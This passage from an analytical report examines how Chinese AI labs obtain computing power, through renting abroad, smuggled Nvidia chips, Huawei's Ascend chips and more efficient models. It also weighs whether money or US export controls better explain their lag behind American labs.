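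The case also shows that smuggling can be hard to tell from renting. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, one of the blacklisted companies, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Malaysian data centre. If the chips stayed in Malaysia and their owner wasn't Chinese, this may have been legal at the time. The Information links Alice Huang to more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China. That would buy about 230,000 H100s, half of ChinaTalk's estimate for all smuggled chips, so it matters a great deal how many of them entered China.

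### Huawei and Cambricon

Huawei, the telecoms company, accounts for about 78% of the Chinese-made computing power in ChinaTalk's estimate. Cambricon, which specialises in AI chips, had sold about 170,000 of them. Each has only about a quarter of an H100's processing performance, so together they make up 5% of the Chinese-made total. Alibaba's chip unit had supplied more than Cambricon.

Huawei's latest AI chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the processing performance of Nvidia's H100 from 2022, according to a 2026 Epoch AI study of Huawei's plans. By this measure it is weaker than Huawei's 910C from 2025. Many of the 910C's dies came from TSMC, but Huawei now depends on SMIC, whose process is less mature. Larger dies are more likely to contain defects, so Huawei probably made the 950's dies about 40% smaller to get more usable ones from each wafer.

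Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Those chips would provide as much computing power as 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4% of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia is likely to produce.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the main limit on Huawei's output. Epoch AI estimates that only 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips will use Chinese HBM. Half will be a version of the 950 whose slower memory is better suited to reading a user's request than to writing the reply. Most of the rest depend on foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and the stockpile will probably run out in 2026. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories could supply it in 2028, its output would reach only 11% of Nvidia's.

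Chinese memory production is growing quickly, but as the gap in memory supply narrows, the weakness of Huawei's chips will matter more. In 2026, Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei, and Epoch AI expects this ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead over Huawei in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from about three times to nine.

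Huawei partly makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. One current system joins 384 chips, and Huawei plans to ship one with 8,192 in late 2026. Larger systems need good software to keep data from being delayed between distant chips, and Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers.

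Demand for Huawei's Ascend 950 chips still far exceeds supply. According to an unconfirmed record of DeepSeek's investor meeting in May 2026, the company wanted 200,000 of them and Huawei offered about 16,000. The full order would have taken nearly a fifth of the 950s that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make that year. The 16,000 chips would provide about as much computing power as 8,000 H100s.

### Needing less computing power

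The researcher Kyle Chan told a House committee that limited access to compute and capital had helped push Chinese labs towards efficiency. DeepSeek's technical reports describe several ways the company became more efficient.

One way to reduce the computing power a model needs is a mixture-of-experts design, which divides much of the model into many small networks called experts and uses only a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word). DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, but uses only 37 billion per token, so it needs about 6% of the arithmetic of a conventional model of the same size. This comparison exaggerates the saving, because a conventional model could probably perform as well as V3 with fewer parameters.

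DeepSeek's 2024 report on V2, an earlier mixture-of-experts model, has a fairer comparison. Training V2 on a trillion tokens took 172,800 H800-hours, 42.5% fewer than the 300,600 needed for DeepSeek's previous, conventional model, which performed worse. V2 used 69% fewer parameters per token, but chip time fell by less than that, presumably because the chips had to spend time sending data between experts.

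DeepSeek trained V3 mostly with 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast as the usual 16-bit arithmetic but less precise. To limit rounding errors, DeepSeek scaled small blocks of numbers separately and kept sensitive calculations at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result. 8-bit arithmetic doesn't speed up every step, so it cuts the time for a whole training run by less than half.

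A third technique makes it cheaper to serve users. A model stores information about the text it has already read, and V2 compresses this information to take up 93.3% less memory than in DeepSeek's previous model. Along with other changes, this let the same hardware produce text up to 5.76 times as fast.

These savings are real, but they don't give Chinese labs a lasting advantage. DeepSeek published its methods, so American labs can use them on much larger clusters. Some methods can also reduce quality. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026) notes that Chinese developers have relaxed some accuracy requirements to make models faster and cheaper.

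### The four options compared

The table shows the cost of 100,000 H100-equivalents, about as much computing power as DeepSeek wanted from Huawei. It uses the late-2026 B300 prices given earlier, which are $7.19 an hour to rent a chip and $3 million to buy an eight-chip server on the black market. A B300 counts as 2.27 H100s.

Huawei's prices are less certain. Epoch AI assumes $20,000 for an Ascend 950DT, the version with faster memory, and $40,000 for a B300. A complete B300 server costs about 1.7 times as much per chip as the chip alone, and the table is based on the assumption that the same ratio holds for Huawei's servers. Hourly costs for purchased chips are based on four years of constant use and exclude power and buildings, which rental prices include.

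| Option | Cost per H100-equivalent per hour | Money needed | Exposure to the next rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting B300s abroad | $3.16 | $2.8 billion a year, with little up front | High, because most large data centres need a US licence by 17 February 2027 |
| Smuggled B300s | $4.71 | $16.5 billion up front | Already illegal, and exporters may soon have to verify where chips are |
| Ascend 950DTs | $1.94 | $6.8 billion up front | Indirect, through controls on memory, foundries and chipmaking machines |
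| More efficient models | 42.5% less for training, in V2's case | Mainly researchers' pay | Very low |
| For comparison: B300s at the American price | $0.86 | $3 billion up front | Not legally available in China |

At April 2026 black-market prices, smuggled chips cost roughly $1.30 to $1.60 per H100-equivalent per hour. That was less than renting B300s, even at the lower rents of late 2025, so smuggled chips have not always been the most expensive option.

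Huawei's chips look cheapest, but only if a lab can keep them nearly as productive as Nvidia's. For training, they lose their advantage over renting if software problems keep them less than about 60% as productive as Nvidia's. They are more attractive for serving users because, at the prices Epoch AI assumes, Huawei's 950DT offers as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300 does at the American price.

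Renting requires the least cash up front, but it is the easiest option for Washington to cut off. ByteDance would lose far more if that happened than DeepSeek, which has built its own clusters. Garcia Herrero expects much to depend on talks between the United States and China before their trade truce ends on 10 January 2027, five weeks before the licensing deadline for existing data centres.

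## Are Chinese labs held back by money or by chips?

Chinese labs are short of both money and chips, though the balance varies by company. Tencent has had money but couldn't buy enough chips, while MiniMax and Z.ai couldn't afford as much computing power as an American lab has, even at American prices. DeepSeek is in between. At American prices, the $23 billion it raised in 2026 would buy a little over a quarter of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and it would buy far less at the prices Chinese buyers face.

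### The gap in chips

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power run from 5% to 14%, largely because they count different things. Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which leaves out smuggled and rented chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to count where chips ended up. By that measure, China has received about 10% of the computing power sold since 2022, including chips it made itself, and the United States has received 72%. ChinaTalk's estimate, which includes chips rented abroad, is 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or 14% of a world total of about 20 million.

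The American share of new computing power is rising and reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (商傳媒, 2026), a Taiwanese report on Epoch AI's data. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of their total performance, because it depends on less powerful chips.

The main uncertainty is how many chips Chinese companies rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that they could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is the most they could be using, and such a wide range means that nobody outside the cloud companies knows the actual number.

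The gap between individual labs is much wider than the gap between countries. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Anthropic 1.19 million and SpaceXAI 615,000. DeepSeek reportedly had about 20,000 "H-series" chips in May 2026. If each is counted as an H100, OpenAI's end-of-2025 total was 87 times as large and SpaceXAI's was 31 times as large. The DeepSeek figure comes from an unconfirmed record of its investor meeting, and counting the chips as H100s might overstate its computing power, since some could be the much weaker H20.

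### The gap in money

American AI start-ups attracted $109.1 billion of private investment in 2024 and Chinese ones $9.3 billion, according to the newsletter Pantheon Insights. Among large companies, the four biggest American spenders put about eight times as much into capital projects in 2025 as ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent together. Chan told Congress that Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while the four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

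China's six leading AI companies also earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI. This limits how much Chinese labs can spend and how much they can raise from investors.

DeepSeek is much closer to the American labs in money than in chips. In 2026 OpenAI raised about $133 billion, and Anthropic raised about $174 billion from two private rounds and its listing, roughly six and eight times DeepSeek's $23 billion. However, the figure of 20,000 chips for DeepSeek dates from before most of its new money arrived, so the comparison exaggerates how much further behind it was in chips than in money.

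The gaps in spending and chips also affect each other. The chip shortage causes some of the spending gap, as it did at Tencent in 2025.

### Would 50 billion yuan pay for a frontier training run?

According to the meeting record, Liang Wenfeng said that training a model as large as the biggest American ones would take about 50,000 GB300 chips, or 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s. He said the 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) DeepSeek was raising would not pay for it. His claim allows:

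$7.4 billion ÷ 50,000 = $148,000 per chip

The 10,000-chip cluster priced earlier cost about $107,800 per chip, made up of $69,500 for the racks and $38,300 for networking, the building and its power equipment. At American prices, 50,000 chips would cost $5.4 billion, and Liang's claim would be wrong.

Chinese buyers have to pay more. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found that smuggled chips could sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Black-market prices for B300 servers were in about the same range in April 2026 and far higher by autumn. The table applies these multiples only to the racks.

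| Price of racks compared with the American price | Cost per chip | Cost of 50,000 chips | Within $7.4 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | $107,800 | $5.4 billion | Yes |
| 1.5 times | $142,600 | $7.1 billion | Yes |
| 2 times | $177,300 | $8.9 billion | No |
| 4.6 times (October 2026) | $358,000 | $17.9 billion | No |
| 5.5 times (December 2026) | $420,600 | $21.0 billion | No |

Liang's claim holds if racks cost more than about 1.6 times the American price, so it was borderline when he made it in May and clearly true by October. If DeepSeek already had a suitable building, the threshold would rise to about 2 times the American price.

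With Huawei's chips, by contrast, the obstacle was a shortage of chips. At the price assumed earlier, about $34,000 per chip including the rest of the server, 200,000 Ascend 950DTs would cost $6.8 billion. DeepSeek could nearly have afforded them and a place to put them, but Huawei offered only 16,000.

A lab could also rent chips for a single training run instead of buying a cluster that it would keep afterwards. Renting 50,000 B300s for 90 days at the late-2026 rate of $7.19 an hour would cost about $780 million, roughly a tenth of the round. In May 2026 a Chinese lab could still lawfully rent chips abroad without a US licence, but few providers had that many in one place.

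The figure of 50,000 GB300s is reasonable for the frontier model Liang had in mind. Zhang reports that Liang was describing models with about 800 billion active parameters, the ones a model uses for each token. Running at a quarter of their peak speed, 50,000 GB300s would perform about 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. Training usually takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so the cluster could train such a model on 45 trillion tokens in that time, which is a plausible amount.

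Some leading models need less compute. According to Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. About 23,000 GB300s could perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. DeepSeek's new funding would have been enough to buy that many chips at up to four times the American price. Its existing 20,000 H100-equivalents could have performed the same number of operations in about eight months if DeepSeek had used them for nothing else.

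That last condition is unrealistic, because a lab also needs chips for experiments and for serving customers. If DeepSeek made one 90-day run a year on 50,000 chips, and final runs used the same share of its research compute as at MiniMax (22.6%) or Z.ai (12.3%), it would need 55,000 to 102,000 chips for research and training. At American prices, these would cost $6 billion to $11 billion. Adding chips for customers, in the same proportion as MiniMax, would raise the lower figure to $7.6 billion. So even without export controls, the first round would probably not have paid for everything a lab needs to train a model of that size.

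### Splitting DeepSeek's shortage

A rough calculation separates the two causes. Suppose DeepSeek spent all $23 billion from both rounds on GB300 clusters:

| | Chips | H100-equivalents | OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| At American prices | 213,000 | 484,000 | 3.6 |
| At December 2026 black-market prices | 55,000 | 124,000 | 14 |

Lack of money leaves DeepSeek with 3.6 times less computing power than OpenAI had, and the higher prices caused by export controls reduce it by another factor of 3.9. On this measure, money and export controls matter about equally. OpenAI's fleet has grown since, so money now explains more of the gap. But DeepSeek may not be able to find 55,000 smuggled chips at any price, and nearly all Chinese labs are competing for the same supply.

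The supply of chips limits how many Chinese labs can buy, even if they have the money. DeepSeek's $23 billion would nominally buy about 680,000 Ascend 950DTs, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about 320,000 in 2026.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Most estimates put the best Chinese models six months to a year behind the best American ones. Dan Wang puts the lag at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), and Chan says several months or more. Epoch AI calculated early in 2026 that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average since 2023. Zhang reports that, in the meeting record, DeepSeek put its own lag at 12 to 18 months and hoped to cut it to three to six months.

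DeepSeek's estimate may be longer because it describes one lab, while the others describe China's best model at any given time. Liang also had a reason to stress the gap, since he was explaining why DeepSeek needed so much money for chips.

Benchmark scores can make the gap between American and Chinese models look smaller. The website *US vs China* cites Stanford's AI Index for a difference of 2.7 percentage points between the top models from each country in 2026, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in early 2023. But scores bunch together once most good models can do most of a test, so a small difference can represent many months of work. Tests of harder tasks have found larger differences. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, found that the best American model it tried solved over 20% more software and cybersecurity tasks than DeepSeek's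 best.

The lag also varies from one release to the next. According to *China has subverted the AI race* (Cain, 2026), Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third on a leading capability index when it came out in July 2026, behind two American systems. All these comparisons cover only released models, so they miss any stronger ones that labs have not released.

### How much of the lag does compute explain?

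Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, provide a way to convert a difference in compute into a lag. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to place every model on a single scale of capability. They then modelled capability as:

capability = k × ln(training operations) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of a lab's algorithms and data. The estimate of k, 0.168, comes from comparing models of different sizes that Meta trained in the same way, across three generations of Llama. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.3 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold each year, though estimates ranged from no fall to a fiftyfold one.

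Leading models gained 0.55 points of capability a year in total, a little over half of it from better algorithms and the rest from more compute. Kaplan goes further, writing that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains.

If two labs have equally good algorithms, the one with less compute should lag by k × ln(compute ratio) ÷ 0.55 years:

| Compute ratio | What it describes | Predicted lag | Range, using the lowest and highest k |
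|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Wang's estimate for the two countries | 7 months | 5–8 months |
| 9 | Forethought's estimate for the two countries | 8 months | 6–10 months |
| 20 | DeepSeek's claim about its rivals' compute | 11 months | 8–13 months |
| 87 | OpenAI's fleet compared with DeepSeek's | 16 months | 12–19 months |

The ratio of 9 comes from *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), published by the research group Forethought. The predicted lags are close to those that observers report for the two countries and that DeepSeek reports for itself, so compute could explain the whole lag. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the formula applies to the compute in a training run, while most of these ratios compare entire fleets, which labs divide in different ways.

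The match may also hide influences that cancel out. A lab with fewer chips runs fewer experiments, which should leave it with worse algorithms and a longer lag. But Chinese labs can use methods that others have discovered. Luong (2026) argues in *Two Loops* that China's labs stay near the frontier despite their lack of compute because they publish their models and code. Anthropic says Chinese labs also distil American models, which means they train their own models on the American models' answers.

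If, as Kaplan found, a leading model can take under 10²⁶ operations to train, many labs can find enough chips for the final run. Having more compute then matters most for the thousands of experiments that produce better algorithms. This fits Kaplan's view that compute is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

### Do the controls work?

Supporters of export controls argue that the controls limit how large a model China can train and how many people it can serve. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is good evidence of a limit on scale. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite images that the site has up to 286 megawatts for AI equipment, nearly three times what 50,000 GB300s would need. Yet it has only about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest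 AI data centre. China can supply the land and electricity, but the controls deny Huawei the machines it needs to make better chips.

Critics reply that better algorithms make such limits temporary. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) argued that Kaplan's figures are bad news for any policy that relies on restricting compute, because clusters too small for anyone to monitor may soon be able to train dangerous models. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Kaplan was describing most of the year's Claude models, and that the largest could have used more compute.

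Export controls can't keep a given capability out of China for long, as critics say, but they can still preserve a lead because the leaders benefit from better algorithms too. Parrack expects that lead to become more valuable, because once AI does much of the research itself, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and more AI workers. Parrack also considers the objection that China could pool its chips while American companies compete. ChinaTalk's figure for China, 2.8 million H100-equivalents, is more than any single American lab had at the end of 2025. But these would be hard to pool, because over a third are rented abroad and the rest are a mixture of incompatible chips in many places.

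A second criticism of export controls is that they push money into Chinese chips, as the 2027 budgets of Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance suggest. Epoch AI describes a possible feedback loop in which labs forced to use Huawei's chips find faults in its software, Huawei fixes them, and the chips become more attractive. So far this effect is small, and Chinese labs still choose Nvidia when they can. David Feith of the Hudson Institute cites an estimate that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States.

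China would probably have supported its chipmakers even without export controls. It set up its first national semiconductor fund in 2014, eight years before the controls on AI chips, and in 2026 it limited imports of H200s that Washington was willing to license. Some of the current shortage is therefore Beijing's choice. But the controls gave Chinese companies a much stronger commercial reason to buy Chinese chips.

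The controls have cost Nvidia much of its revenue in China. But while chips are scarce, other customers buy the ones China can't. Nvidia's quarterly revenue doubled to $115.8 billion in the year to October 2026, with little contribution from China. The loss would become serious if the worldwide shortage ended, because Chinese customers might by then have moved permanently to Huawei.

Smugglers also get chips into China despite the controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is that they had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median is about 50% higher than ChinaTalk's, partly because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers carried more of the newest chips. Trade records also suggest smuggling. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server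 exports to China.

Chips smuggled on this scale provide perhaps a third of China's computing power, but only about 3% of the world's. B300 servers cost five times as much in Shenzhen as in America, which would not happen if smugglers could easily meet demand. The high price is the clearest sign that the controls still restrict supply, though Beijing's own import limits also push it up.

### Have the controls changed how labs raise money?

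Export controls have probably made Chinese funding rounds larger, since rising chip prices were one reason DeepSeek doubled the target for its second round. But rounds grew just as fast where no controls applied. Anthropic, for example, raised $13 billion in September 2025 and $65 billion in May 2026. Most of the growth in Chinese rounds therefore probably comes from the worldwide boom in AI funding, though the controls also raise the price of each unit of computing power.

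The export controls explain less of the Chinese state's growing role. State-affiliated investors already supplied most of the capital in Chinese private equity in 2021, before the first AI chip ban. Since January 2025, separate US investment rules have barred Americans from funding Chinese companies that develop the most powerful AI models, which removed a major alternative to state money. Public investment also occurs in countries that aren't under export controls. For example, the French state investment bank has backed Mistral. SMIC's and CXMT's investments in DeepSeek are easier to trace to the controls, which steer Chinese labs towards the chips and memory that these companies make.

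Chinese labs have also listed much earlier in their growth than American ones. MiniMax went public after earning $79 million in a year, while Anthropic waited until it was earning about $17 billion a quarter. China's buy-back clauses explain this more directly than export controls do, though expensive chips add to the pressure to list by using up private money sooner. DeepSeek had plenty of willing investors and could put off listing.

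The controls may also make it harder for Chinese labs to borrow money for chips. CoreWeave and Mistral have both borrowed to buy chips. A Chinese lender would take a much larger risk on a server that cost five times the American price, because the server's value could collapse if Washington or Beijing relaxed its rules. A lab that buys chips on the black market therefore has to pay for most of them by selling shares or using a parent company's profits.
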